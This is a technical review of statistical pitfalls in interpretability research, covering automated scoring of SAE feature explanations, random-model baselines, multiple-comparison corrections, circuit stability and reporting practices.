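An explanation can score well even if it is much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from Bills and colleagues in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. In a detection test with 50 active passages and 50 random ones, a scorer using the broad explanation would label every active passage correctly. If "stop" appeared in only one of the random passages, the scorer would be 99% accurate. To expose the error, the test would need passages that contain "stop" but do not activate the unit.

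*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used a stricter standard, under which a neuron should be active on all texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates.

### Explaining models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the untrained-model comparison on SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

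- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared

The last version was a control that should have been impossible to explain, because a word no longer had a consistent vector.

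They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama-3.1-70B write and score the explanations, and reported the AUC for fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest model. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison because an untrained model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

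The random models' features were mostly simple. For example, one feature in the fourth layer of an untrained model was active on the word "papers". Even a random network gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find such features, and a language model can easily explain them.

Heap and colleagues measured the simplicity of features by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, where features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had explanations that scored well.

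The average fuzzing score did not show this difference. A high average is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim, however, that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested only one family of models and used one language model to write the explanations. They also note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear gap between trained and random models.

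### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In a less strict version, the directions could change during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, they froze the encoder at random values.

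To score an SAE, they chose 200 of its features at random and had GPT-4o-mini explain each one from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the explanation to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the softer version (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The version with the frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

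The 0.88 is less damaging than it sounds, because directions can still learn a lot under a cosine limit of 0.8. A direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which is enough to go from a right angle with a useful direction to a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The encoder matters even more because it determines when a feature is active, which is all that the explanation score measures. It was trained without restriction in both versions with a restricted decoder. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore the closest to a random baseline for this score, and the ordinary SAE beat it easily. The experiment shows that a high explanation score isn't evidence that the decoder's directions match the model's own, but it doesn't show that random features are as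 easy to explain as learned ones.

Random directions also did as well as learned ones on another common test, in which researchers look for the single feature that best detects a concept, such as a programming language or a profession. In one comparison, the SAE with a fully frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some feature by chance.

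### How far the settings move a score

Two research groups may get different scores for the same SAE because they test it differently. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four settings one at a time: the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE's architecture.

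The four settings together accounted for more of the variation than architecture did, in both models and on every score. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the source of the text accounted for 50%.

The next table shows how consistently individual features scored on Pythia-160M. It gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means that the differences between features are all noise. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.)

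| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable because its scores changed a lot when the researchers merely reworded the explanations. But fuzzing was the most consistent of the three methods when only the passages changed. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who selects the best-explained features for closer study may be selecting mostly by luck.

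The problem is smaller than these figures suggest when comparing whole SAEs, because noise in individual features' scores averages out. If a new draw typically moves a feature's score by 0.3, it moves the average of 250 features by about 0.02. The averages were stable under most changes.

Variation caused by the source of the text is harder to average out. Across four sources, one of them computer code, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, so two papers could report scores 0.14 apart for the same SAE if they used different text. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature can have a clear meaning in web text and none in code. But individual features also scored inconsistently across two similar collections of web text.

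The best architecture can also depend on the score. The largest difference between two architectures on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. All these results come from one scorer and one layer of each model, so other setups may be more or less stable.

### Scoring well without the explanation

Varying the settings can't expose a flaw they all share. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such a flaw by asking how well a simple rule could do on the tests without using the explanation.

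Chen took 500 random features of a GPT-2 small SAE from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and their scores. The site had 1,001 fuzzing runs for these features, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run had 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, each 17 tokens long. The language models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

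The rule worked because the software marked the two kinds of passage differently. In an active passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage. If the activations were 10, 4, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere, it marked two tokens. An inactive passage has no active tokens, so the software marked a fixed number of tokens at random. This number was the average count of tokens with activations above zero in the active passages, rounded up. The example passage has four such tokens, although only two were marked. Inactive passages therefore had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

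Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. It uses neither the explanation nor the words of the passage. But Chen had to supply that number for each run, and the software calculates it from the feature's activations, which the language models were not given. Comparing 0.969 with 0.838 is therefore somewhat unfair to the language models.

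To remove this advantage, Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen had devised the rule after seeing the data, so the next test used 500 new features, with the rule fixed in advance. The rule scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

The position of the marks also revealed which passages were active. Neuronpedia had cut the passages so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token (91.3% of active passages). The software reset its random number generator each time, so it marked the same places in every inactive passage of a run, and these rarely included the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark scored 0.979.

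Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Chen then ran a version of the scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs used in the study. It produced the same marks as the reconstruction for every passage and reproduced the order in which each run's passages were stored. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction is right, though nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version the site used.

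The results for Gemma-2-2B are less certain because Chen found only 27 runs, covering 12 features. The counting rule scored 0.981 when given the number and 0.837 without it, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The 95% interval for the rule's lead without the number ran from −0.134 to 0.171, so it is unclear whether a rule that isn't given the number can beat language models on Gemma.

Other tests had similar flaws. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software always marks the same position in inactive passages. Chen built passages with a copy of the software's method, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on them.

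OpenAI's simulation tests mix the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. For 400 neurons, Chen calculated the score of a predictor given each passage's true average activation but no information about which tokens are active. Its correlation averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. A good explanation should help a scorer recognise which passages activate the neuron, so rewarding this is not entirely a flaw. But a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from recognising passages and how much from finding the right tokens.

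### Real and shuffled explanations

A language model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B used the marks, Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length. This reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499 but changed Llama's by only −0.001, so Llama's score hadn't depended on the marks.

Chen couldn't repeat this with Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had withdrawn it. But in the stored runs, Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama, the difference was 4 points. Gemini may therefore have relied partly on position, although passages with an unmarked middle token could also be harder to judge.

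A score of 0.838 is thus weak evidence that a language model used the explanation, because a rule can score higher without it. One way to get stronger evidence is to shuffle the explanations, so that the scorer sees the same passages with another feature's explanation. This removes the match between explanation and feature without changing what the scorer can learn from the passages alone.

Chen scored explanations of 49 features on natural text. For each feature, Chen cut 64-token passages from OpenWebText, usually five active and five random, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in a passage. The passages had no marks, and a rule that always picked the middle token had a correlation of 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It used a ten-level scale to rate how well each token fitted the explanation.

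| Scorer | Correlation with real explanations | Correlation with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev did better with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features, which is good evidence that the explanations carry information about the features and that Jev used it. But the explanations are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations. A low simulation score may also reflect a weak scorer instead of a bad explanation. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev had correlations close to zero even with real explanations.

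Jev had a higher correlation, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's stored passages. These passages were shorter and also differed in the position of the strongest activation, so Chen varied length and position separately for 43 features. Using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the correlation by 0.084. Centring the strongest activation, which makes a simple rule so accurate, lowered Jev's correlation by 0.006.

### Levels and rankings

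Scores can be too high for every feature and still rank the features correctly. Chen's results give reason not to treat the level of a score as evidence about an explanation, but they don't show that any published ranking is wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored passages and on natural text, with a rank correlation of 0.732.

Chen also ran a preregistered test for distorted rankings and found none. To check the test, Chen planted a position cue in the passages for half of 43 features, and the test missed it in all 200 trials. The cue had raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so there may have been little to detect, and we still don't know whether the test would detect a real distortion.

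Chen could check only one published comparison between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues reported fuzzing scores of 0.76 for an SAE with about 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with about 16,000, both trained on Gemma-2-9B. When Chen rescored them with Llama 3.1 70B, removing the cues in the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But even with the original marks, the smaller SAE scored 0.025 higher, which reverses the published order but could be due to chance.

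Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, not how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues therefore also proposed scoring explanations by intervening on the feature, and found that this accounted for some features that the other scores missed.

Birardi and Paulo also used their feature swaps to compare automatic labels with a person's. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of 49 other states. The swaps worked for 40 states when all the labels were automatic and for 38 when a person had labelled the features for Texas.

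## Allowing for selection and chance

Researchers who score thousands of features, or every attention head in a model, will get some high scores by luck. Neuroscientists face the same problem, because one brain scan can involve tens of thousands of separate tests. In the best-known demonstration, a scan of a dead fish appeared to show brain activity.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 small blocks, called voxels, and tested whether the signal in each was stronger while a photograph was showing than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value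 is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

Sixteen voxels passed, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about eight would pass by chance even if the noise behaved ideally. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to cluster, which makes them look more convincing. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

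The standard corrections removed the false result, so the study is a poor argument against brain scanning. But many researchers weren't using them. In a longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for multiple tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose. It correlates the sentiment of film reviews with the main directions of variation in each layer of the random copy of BERT described earlier. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, although according to the paper they would probably not survive a correction.

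### The best of many heads

The same thing happens when a researcher scores every head in a model and reports the highest score. The next table shows what to expect if the scores are pure noise, independent and normally distributed.

| Heads searched | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that at least one head has p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.9 | 71% |
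| 144 | 2.6 | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | over 99.9% |

A head chosen in advance would score at least 1.9 standard deviations above the mean by chance only about 3% of the time. But the best of 24 heads would be expected to score about that high by chance alone. The expected best score is lower if the heads' scores are positively correlated, and higher if extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution.

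Picking the highest scorer from many candidates can't explain every high score. The highest eigenvalue score among 24 random 64 × 64 matrices of the kind described earlier would be about 0.04, far below the 0.615 of Panchal's top head.

The number of comparisons may also exceed the number of heads. A researcher who tries three copying scores on 144 heads makes 432 comparisons, although many of them are closely related.

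### Correcting for the number of heads

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of heads searched. For an overall threshold of 0.05, a head needs a p-value of 0.0021 or less in a search of 24 heads, and 0.00035 or less in a search of 144. On a normal distribution, these thresholds are about 2.9 and 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives in the search to 5% at most, whether or not the tests are independent. Bennett and colleagues point out that it can be too strict when the tests are correlated, and so discard real effects.

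A researcher who only wants a list of heads to study further may accept a few false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the reported heads. The researcher ranks the p-values of all n heads from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/n, and reports every head up to that rank.

For example, suppose the four smallest p-values among 24 heads are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four ranks are about 0.0021, 0.0042, 0.0063 and 0.0083, so the procedure reports three heads, while Bonferroni would report only one.

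### Double dipping

Even when a head passes a correction, its score is probably too high. The top-scoring head usually has both a high true score and some luck, and the luck won't carry over to new prompts. Suppose the true scores of 144 heads have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the choice of prompts adds noise with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring head would score about 0.37 above the average on the prompts used to find it, but only about 0.19 above on new ones.

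*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit illustrates the problem with a simulated brain region that responds equally to two conditions, A and B. Defining the region as the places where the response to A exceeds the response to a third condition favours places where noise has raised the response to A. The response to A then also appears to exceed the response to B, with a p-value below 0.01. Defining the region with independent data removes this false difference.

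Grouping items by an initial measurement is a less obvious form of selection than picking the best. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) imagine researchers who find no overall change in neurons' firing after some manipulation. When the researchers group the neurons by their earlier activity, the groups appear to respond differently. Neurons with unusually low readings tend to have higher ones the next time, even if the manipulation has no effect. Attention heads would show the same pattern if a researcher grouped them by their scores from before fine-tuning and measured them again afterwards.

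To avoid double dipping, a researcher can divide the work into three steps:

1. Generate two separate sets of prompts.
2. Score every head on the first set and decide which heads to report.
3. Score those heads on the second set and report only these scores.

Huang tested the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small on a second dataset. Testing only those five makes the correction less severe, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 instead of the 0.00035 needed for all 144 heads. Neuroscientists have to pay for more scanner time to get a second dataset, but new prompts for a language model cost very little.

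A second set of prompts protects only against noise that differs between the sets. If both use the same sentence template, a head that responds to a quirk of the template will score well on both. The method also doesn't work for a score computed from the weights alone, because there are no prompts to divide. The researcher can then test the chosen heads with a different kind of measurement. Wang and colleagues did this when they selected the name mover heads by patching and then checked whether those heads copied names.

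### Showing every score

Readers can judge a selected head better if they see the scores of all the others. A score of 0.60 is remarkable if the next highest is 0.20, but not if ten other heads have scores between 0.55 and 0.59.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, make a similar case for brain images, which usually omit all results below the significance threshold. In one of their examples, the standard image shows a single active cluster on the right side of the brain. When they fade the weaker results instead of hiding them, the image shows a fairly symmetrical response, only somewhat stronger on the right.

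Hiding the weaker results also encourages researchers to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't, a mistake that Makin and Orban de Xivry describe. P-values of 0.04 for one head and 0.06 for another are almost no evidence that the first has a greater effect. To claim a difference, the researcher has to test it directly.

### Permutation tests and their floor

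The thresholds in standard deviations given above assume a normal distribution. A permutation test avoids that assumption by comparing the real score with a null distribution from shuffled labels. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The same formula works when the comparison scores come from random heads or from networks with random weights.

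The 1 in the numerator stands for the real score. If there is no effect, the real score is just one of B + 1 equivalent draws, so it has a 1 in B + 1 chance of being the highest. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genomics papers often get this wrong and report p-values that are too low by about 1/B. A p-value can then be exactly 0, and no correction for multiple tests can raise it.

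The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), however large the effect. With 24 random heads, the minimum is 1/25, or 0.04. In Saldaña Ulloa's study, top heads that were 9.6, 4.2 and 2.1 standard deviations above the random heads all had this p-value. None could have passed a Bonferroni correction for the study's eight models, which requires a p-value of 0.00625 or less. Still, if the eight tests were independent and there were no real effects, three or more would reach the minimum only about 3 times in 1,000.

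Stricter claims need more draws. These are the minimum numbers, and they are enough only if the real score beats every draw.

| Claim | p-value needed | Minimum number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| One head chosen in advance, significant at 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 |
| One head chosen in advance, significant at 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 |
| One head chosen in advance, significant at 0.001 | 0.001 | 999 |
| Best of 24 heads, significant at 0.05 after Bonferroni | 0.0021 | 479 |
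| Best of 144 heads, significant at 0.05 after Bonferroni | 0.00035 | 2,879 |

A model may not have enough heads to supply these draws. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so comparing one head with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/144, or 0.007. If the comparison heads must come from the same layer, there are only 11, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so no single head could reach 0.05. Sets of several heads allow many more combinations, and a researcher can generate as many heads with random weights as needed.

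A permutation test can also correct for the search. In each draw, the researcher scores all 144 heads under the null and keeps only the highest score, then compares the real best head's score with these highest scores. This accounts for the number of heads and any correlation between them, so 99 draws are enough to reach a p-value of 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 networks with random weights for each of three tests, so the p-values could not fall below about 0.01. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the locations of places from their names, and the random versions kept the trained embeddings. The final layers of the trained model scored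 about 25 standard deviations above these random versions. The p-value could not reflect a gap that large, so it is worth reporting the effect size alongside it.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have detected it.

### How much circuits change

Circuit discovery algorithms also search through many connections, often thousands, and chance affects which ones they keep. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when the prompts or settings change. The study used the gradient-based method EAP and its variants to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the name task, subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year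 later than the one in the prompt.

They varied the prompts in three ways. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others (about 37% on average). They also generated new prompts from the same source and paraphrased existing ones. They measured overlap as Makou and colleagues did.

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Share of prompts where the circuit and the full model disagreed |
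|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, perhaps partly because a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

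The settings could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama. On the year task, one combination produced a circuit of 10 connections and another produced one of 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections out of 35 distinct ones.

The lowest overlap on the name task, 0.071, is less informative. It amounts to one shared connection out of 14, and all the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect such poor circuits to be stable. For subject–verb agreement, the overlaps with the typical circuit were all above 0.5.

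Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half the mean, while for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean.

An average over many prompts is steadier than these figures may suggest. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts will typically be off by about 5%. But the algorithm keeps or rejects each connection, and when many connections have averages close to the cut-off, small errors can change which ones it keeps. The important connections might still be stable. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every connection equally and could miss a stable core like the one Makou and colleagues found.

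They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own bootstrap average of 0.56 is well below that.

### When several explanations fit

More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but they might not lead to a single circuit. The two circuits for the year task shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this a deeper problem than noise. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if different answers would fit equally well even with unlimited data of the kind available.

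The paper argues more broadly that an explanation is a statistical estimate. A researcher fits a simple model to a complicated network, much as a statistician fits a line to scattered points. The researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The paper recommends that researchers state these choices, report how uncertain the result is, and test it against rival hypotheses. One rival hypothesis is that the same method would find an equally good explanation in a network with random weights.

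A small example from the paper shows how different explanations can score equally well. A network receives an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the units and sets the others to 0.

| Units kept | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, with A forced to 1 | Input 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
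| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the circuits reproduce the network's normal output perfectly. More data can't separate them, because the network has only two possible inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and nothing about the network favours either one. The last two columns show that when the researcher forces one unit to 1, only the circuit with both units still matches the network.

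In a large network, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper recommends that they report every explanation that fits until they find interventions that do. This advice applies even if a network has one true algorithm, because researchers still need evidence that singles it out. The approach is less useful for exploratory work, which the paper exempts. It also doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, though it lets readers see which questions they chose.

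### What exact weights leave uncertain

Researchers can read every weight in a trained model. An eigenvalue copying score computed from those weights comes out the same each time, so it has no sampling error and a confidence interval would be pointless. The effect of ablating a head on one particular prompt is also exact. If a claim covers only one model and a short list of inputs, a researcher can check them all.

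Most claims cover more than the prompts tested. A researcher who reports that a head copies names usually means names in general, but has tested only a sample. Searching many heads for the highest score also calls for a control, even when every score is exact, because one of them will always rank first. To learn whether its score is unusual, the researcher needs to know how high the best head would score in comparable networks with random weights. Full access to the model makes this easier, since researchers can create as many random copies as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

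Training is another source of chance. A model trained again from different starting weights may develop different heads, so a claim about transformers in general needs evidence from several training runs, even if one model has been tested on 10,000 prompts. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the equivalent mistake in a study of 10 people, each measured twice. With 10 data points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at 0.05. If the researchers wrongly treat the 20 measurements as independent, 0.44 appears to be enough.

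## Reporting a result so that readers can check it

Readers can't allow for a search over 144 heads if the researcher doesn't report it, and they can't tell which test a head passed if the researcher writes only "copying score" without the formula. Only the researcher has these details, and they usually take little time to write down.

### What a report should contain

| What to report | Error it helps readers catch |
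|---|---|
| The exact formula, inputs and code | A bug, or two different measures with the same name |
| The score of every component | An ordinary score that looks remarkable on its own |
| How the researcher chose the component, and on which prompts | A score that is high partly by luck |
| The score of the best trivial rule on the same items, and of a matched random comparison | A score that needs no explanation, or no training |
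| The uncertainty, and what it covers | Noise that looks like a difference, or one training run that stands in for all models |
| The tests that failed, including positive controls | A result that holds under only one method, or a test that couldn't have detected the effect |
| The claim, with its model, inputs and kind of evidence | A claim about cause that rests on weights or attention alone |

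A formula is often not enough to reproduce a score. Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 small's SAE features on passages stored by Neuronpedia. The median correlation between the recomputed and stored activations was 0.978 with the special token that marks the beginning of a text and 0.082 without it. If a report named the model, the SAE and the passages but not this token, even a careful reader would compute the wrong numbers.

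Failed tests matter because they can change what the successful ones mean. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that the correct name's lead rose slightly when they ablated the name mover heads. If they had left this out, their other results would have suggested that the model needs those heads.

### Rewriting a claim about a copying head

Here is a typical flattering sentence about a hypothetical head: "Head 9.4 is a copying head that the model uses to recall names (copying score 0.96)." A checkable version is longer:

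> Head 9.4 had the highest copying score of the model's 144 heads. The score is the share of names that rank among the five highest logits when the head's OV circuit is applied to the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer. Head 9.4 scored 96% on the 500 names used for the search and 91% on 500 new names (95% interval 88% to 93%). The next-best head scored 89% on the new names, and none of 1,000 heads with random weights scored above 1%. On 300 name prompts, replacing the head's output with its average lowered the correct name's lead by 0.1 (95% interval −0.1 to 0.3), so this test does not show that the model needs the head.

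The new version supports a narrower claim. The head's weights would copy most names if the head attended to them, and chance can't explain that. But another head does almost as well, and the fall from 96% to 91% suggests that luck raised the original score. The new version drops the words "uses to recall names" because the only test of whether the model uses the head found no clear effect. The 95% interval accounts for variation in the choice of names but not between training runs, so the claim applies only to this model.

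### A shortcut that hid connections between heads

Even researchers who report a formula can make a mistake in computing it. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know which first-layer heads in their two-layer model pass information to which second-layer heads. To measure how strongly an earlier head feeds a later head's keys, they used

‖W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_O · W_V‖ / (‖W_Qᵀ · W_K‖ × ‖W_O · W_V‖)

Here W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

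The researchers had written a software library to speed up calculations with large matrices. It used the same shortcut as the eigenvalue copying score, which moves the first matrix in a product to the end to get a smaller result with the same nonzero eigenvalues. But the library also applied this shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it is not valid. Two small matrices show why:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues | Frobenius norm |
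|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| AB | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| BA | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

AB and BA have the same eigenvalues, but the norm of AB is 1 and the norm of BA is 0. If AB described a connection between two heads, a calculation that mistakenly used the norm of BA would miss it.

In the original diagram, the induction heads had a significant connection to only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. In the corrected diagram, that connection is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of induction therefore still holds, but the model's circuit is less simple than the original diagram showed.

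The error was easy to miss because the faulty formula gave high values when a later head built its query from the directions that an earlier head had written to. An induction head does this with the previous-token head, so the diagram showed the connection that the theory predicted and filtered out others.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, published the correction alongside the original text. The correction gives the cause of the error, both diagrams and the change in interpretation, and it confirms that the error affected no other diagram. Comparing the norm computed with and without the shortcut for a few small random matrices would have caught the bug, but the same test on eigenvalues would have passed.

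### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

Some researchers now decide what would count as success before they look at the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to check whether brackets match. McCann wanted to test a complete description of the model and set four thresholds:

- The description's predictions had to differ from the model's by less than 0.0001, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.
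- Its weights had to match the model's with a mean squared error below 0.001.
- The predicted effects of patching single components had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.
- The predicted effects of ablating single components had to do the same.

McCann argues that researchers can quietly weaken a vague claim when the evidence disappoints them, but not a claim that commits them to a number. The first test supports this, since the result was 1.74 times the threshold and McCann reports it as a failure.

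The model passed the other three tests, but McCann explains that it could hardly have failed them. The description was the trained model itself with some rescaling absorbed into the weights, so the weights matched automatically. McCann had planned to predict the patching effects from gradients, but in five training runs those predictions had correlations of only −0.63 to 0.59 with the measured effects. McCann then kept the threshold of 0.99 but switched to integrated gradients, a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors. This guaranteed a pass, and the correlations rose above 0.9995.

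A more informative test used a description based on one training run to predict effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold. McCann investigated why and found that separately trained models use rotated versions of the same internal coordinates.

Researchers should therefore choose the method as well as the threshold in advance, and check before they start that the test can fail, for example by running it on a description they know to be wrong. They will still need to change plans sometimes. Chen puts a dagger next to every analysis chosen after seeing the data, so readers know which results to treat with more caution.

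### Reusable pipelines

Shared software can prevent some mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues built MURANO, an open-source tool that represents an experiment as a series of steps, such as recording activations, ablating heads and computing a score. Each step declares its inputs and outputs. Before running a step, MURANO checks that the inputs exist and have the declared type. It also names heads in a standard way, which reduces the risk that two parts of an experiment use the same label for different heads.

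MURANO can't check whether an experiment answers the researcher's question. For instance, when it patches the path from one head to another, the feed-forward layers in between can change too unless the user freezes them. Both versions run without an error, but only the frozen version isolates the direct path. Shared software can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. The 2021 bug, for example, was in a library.

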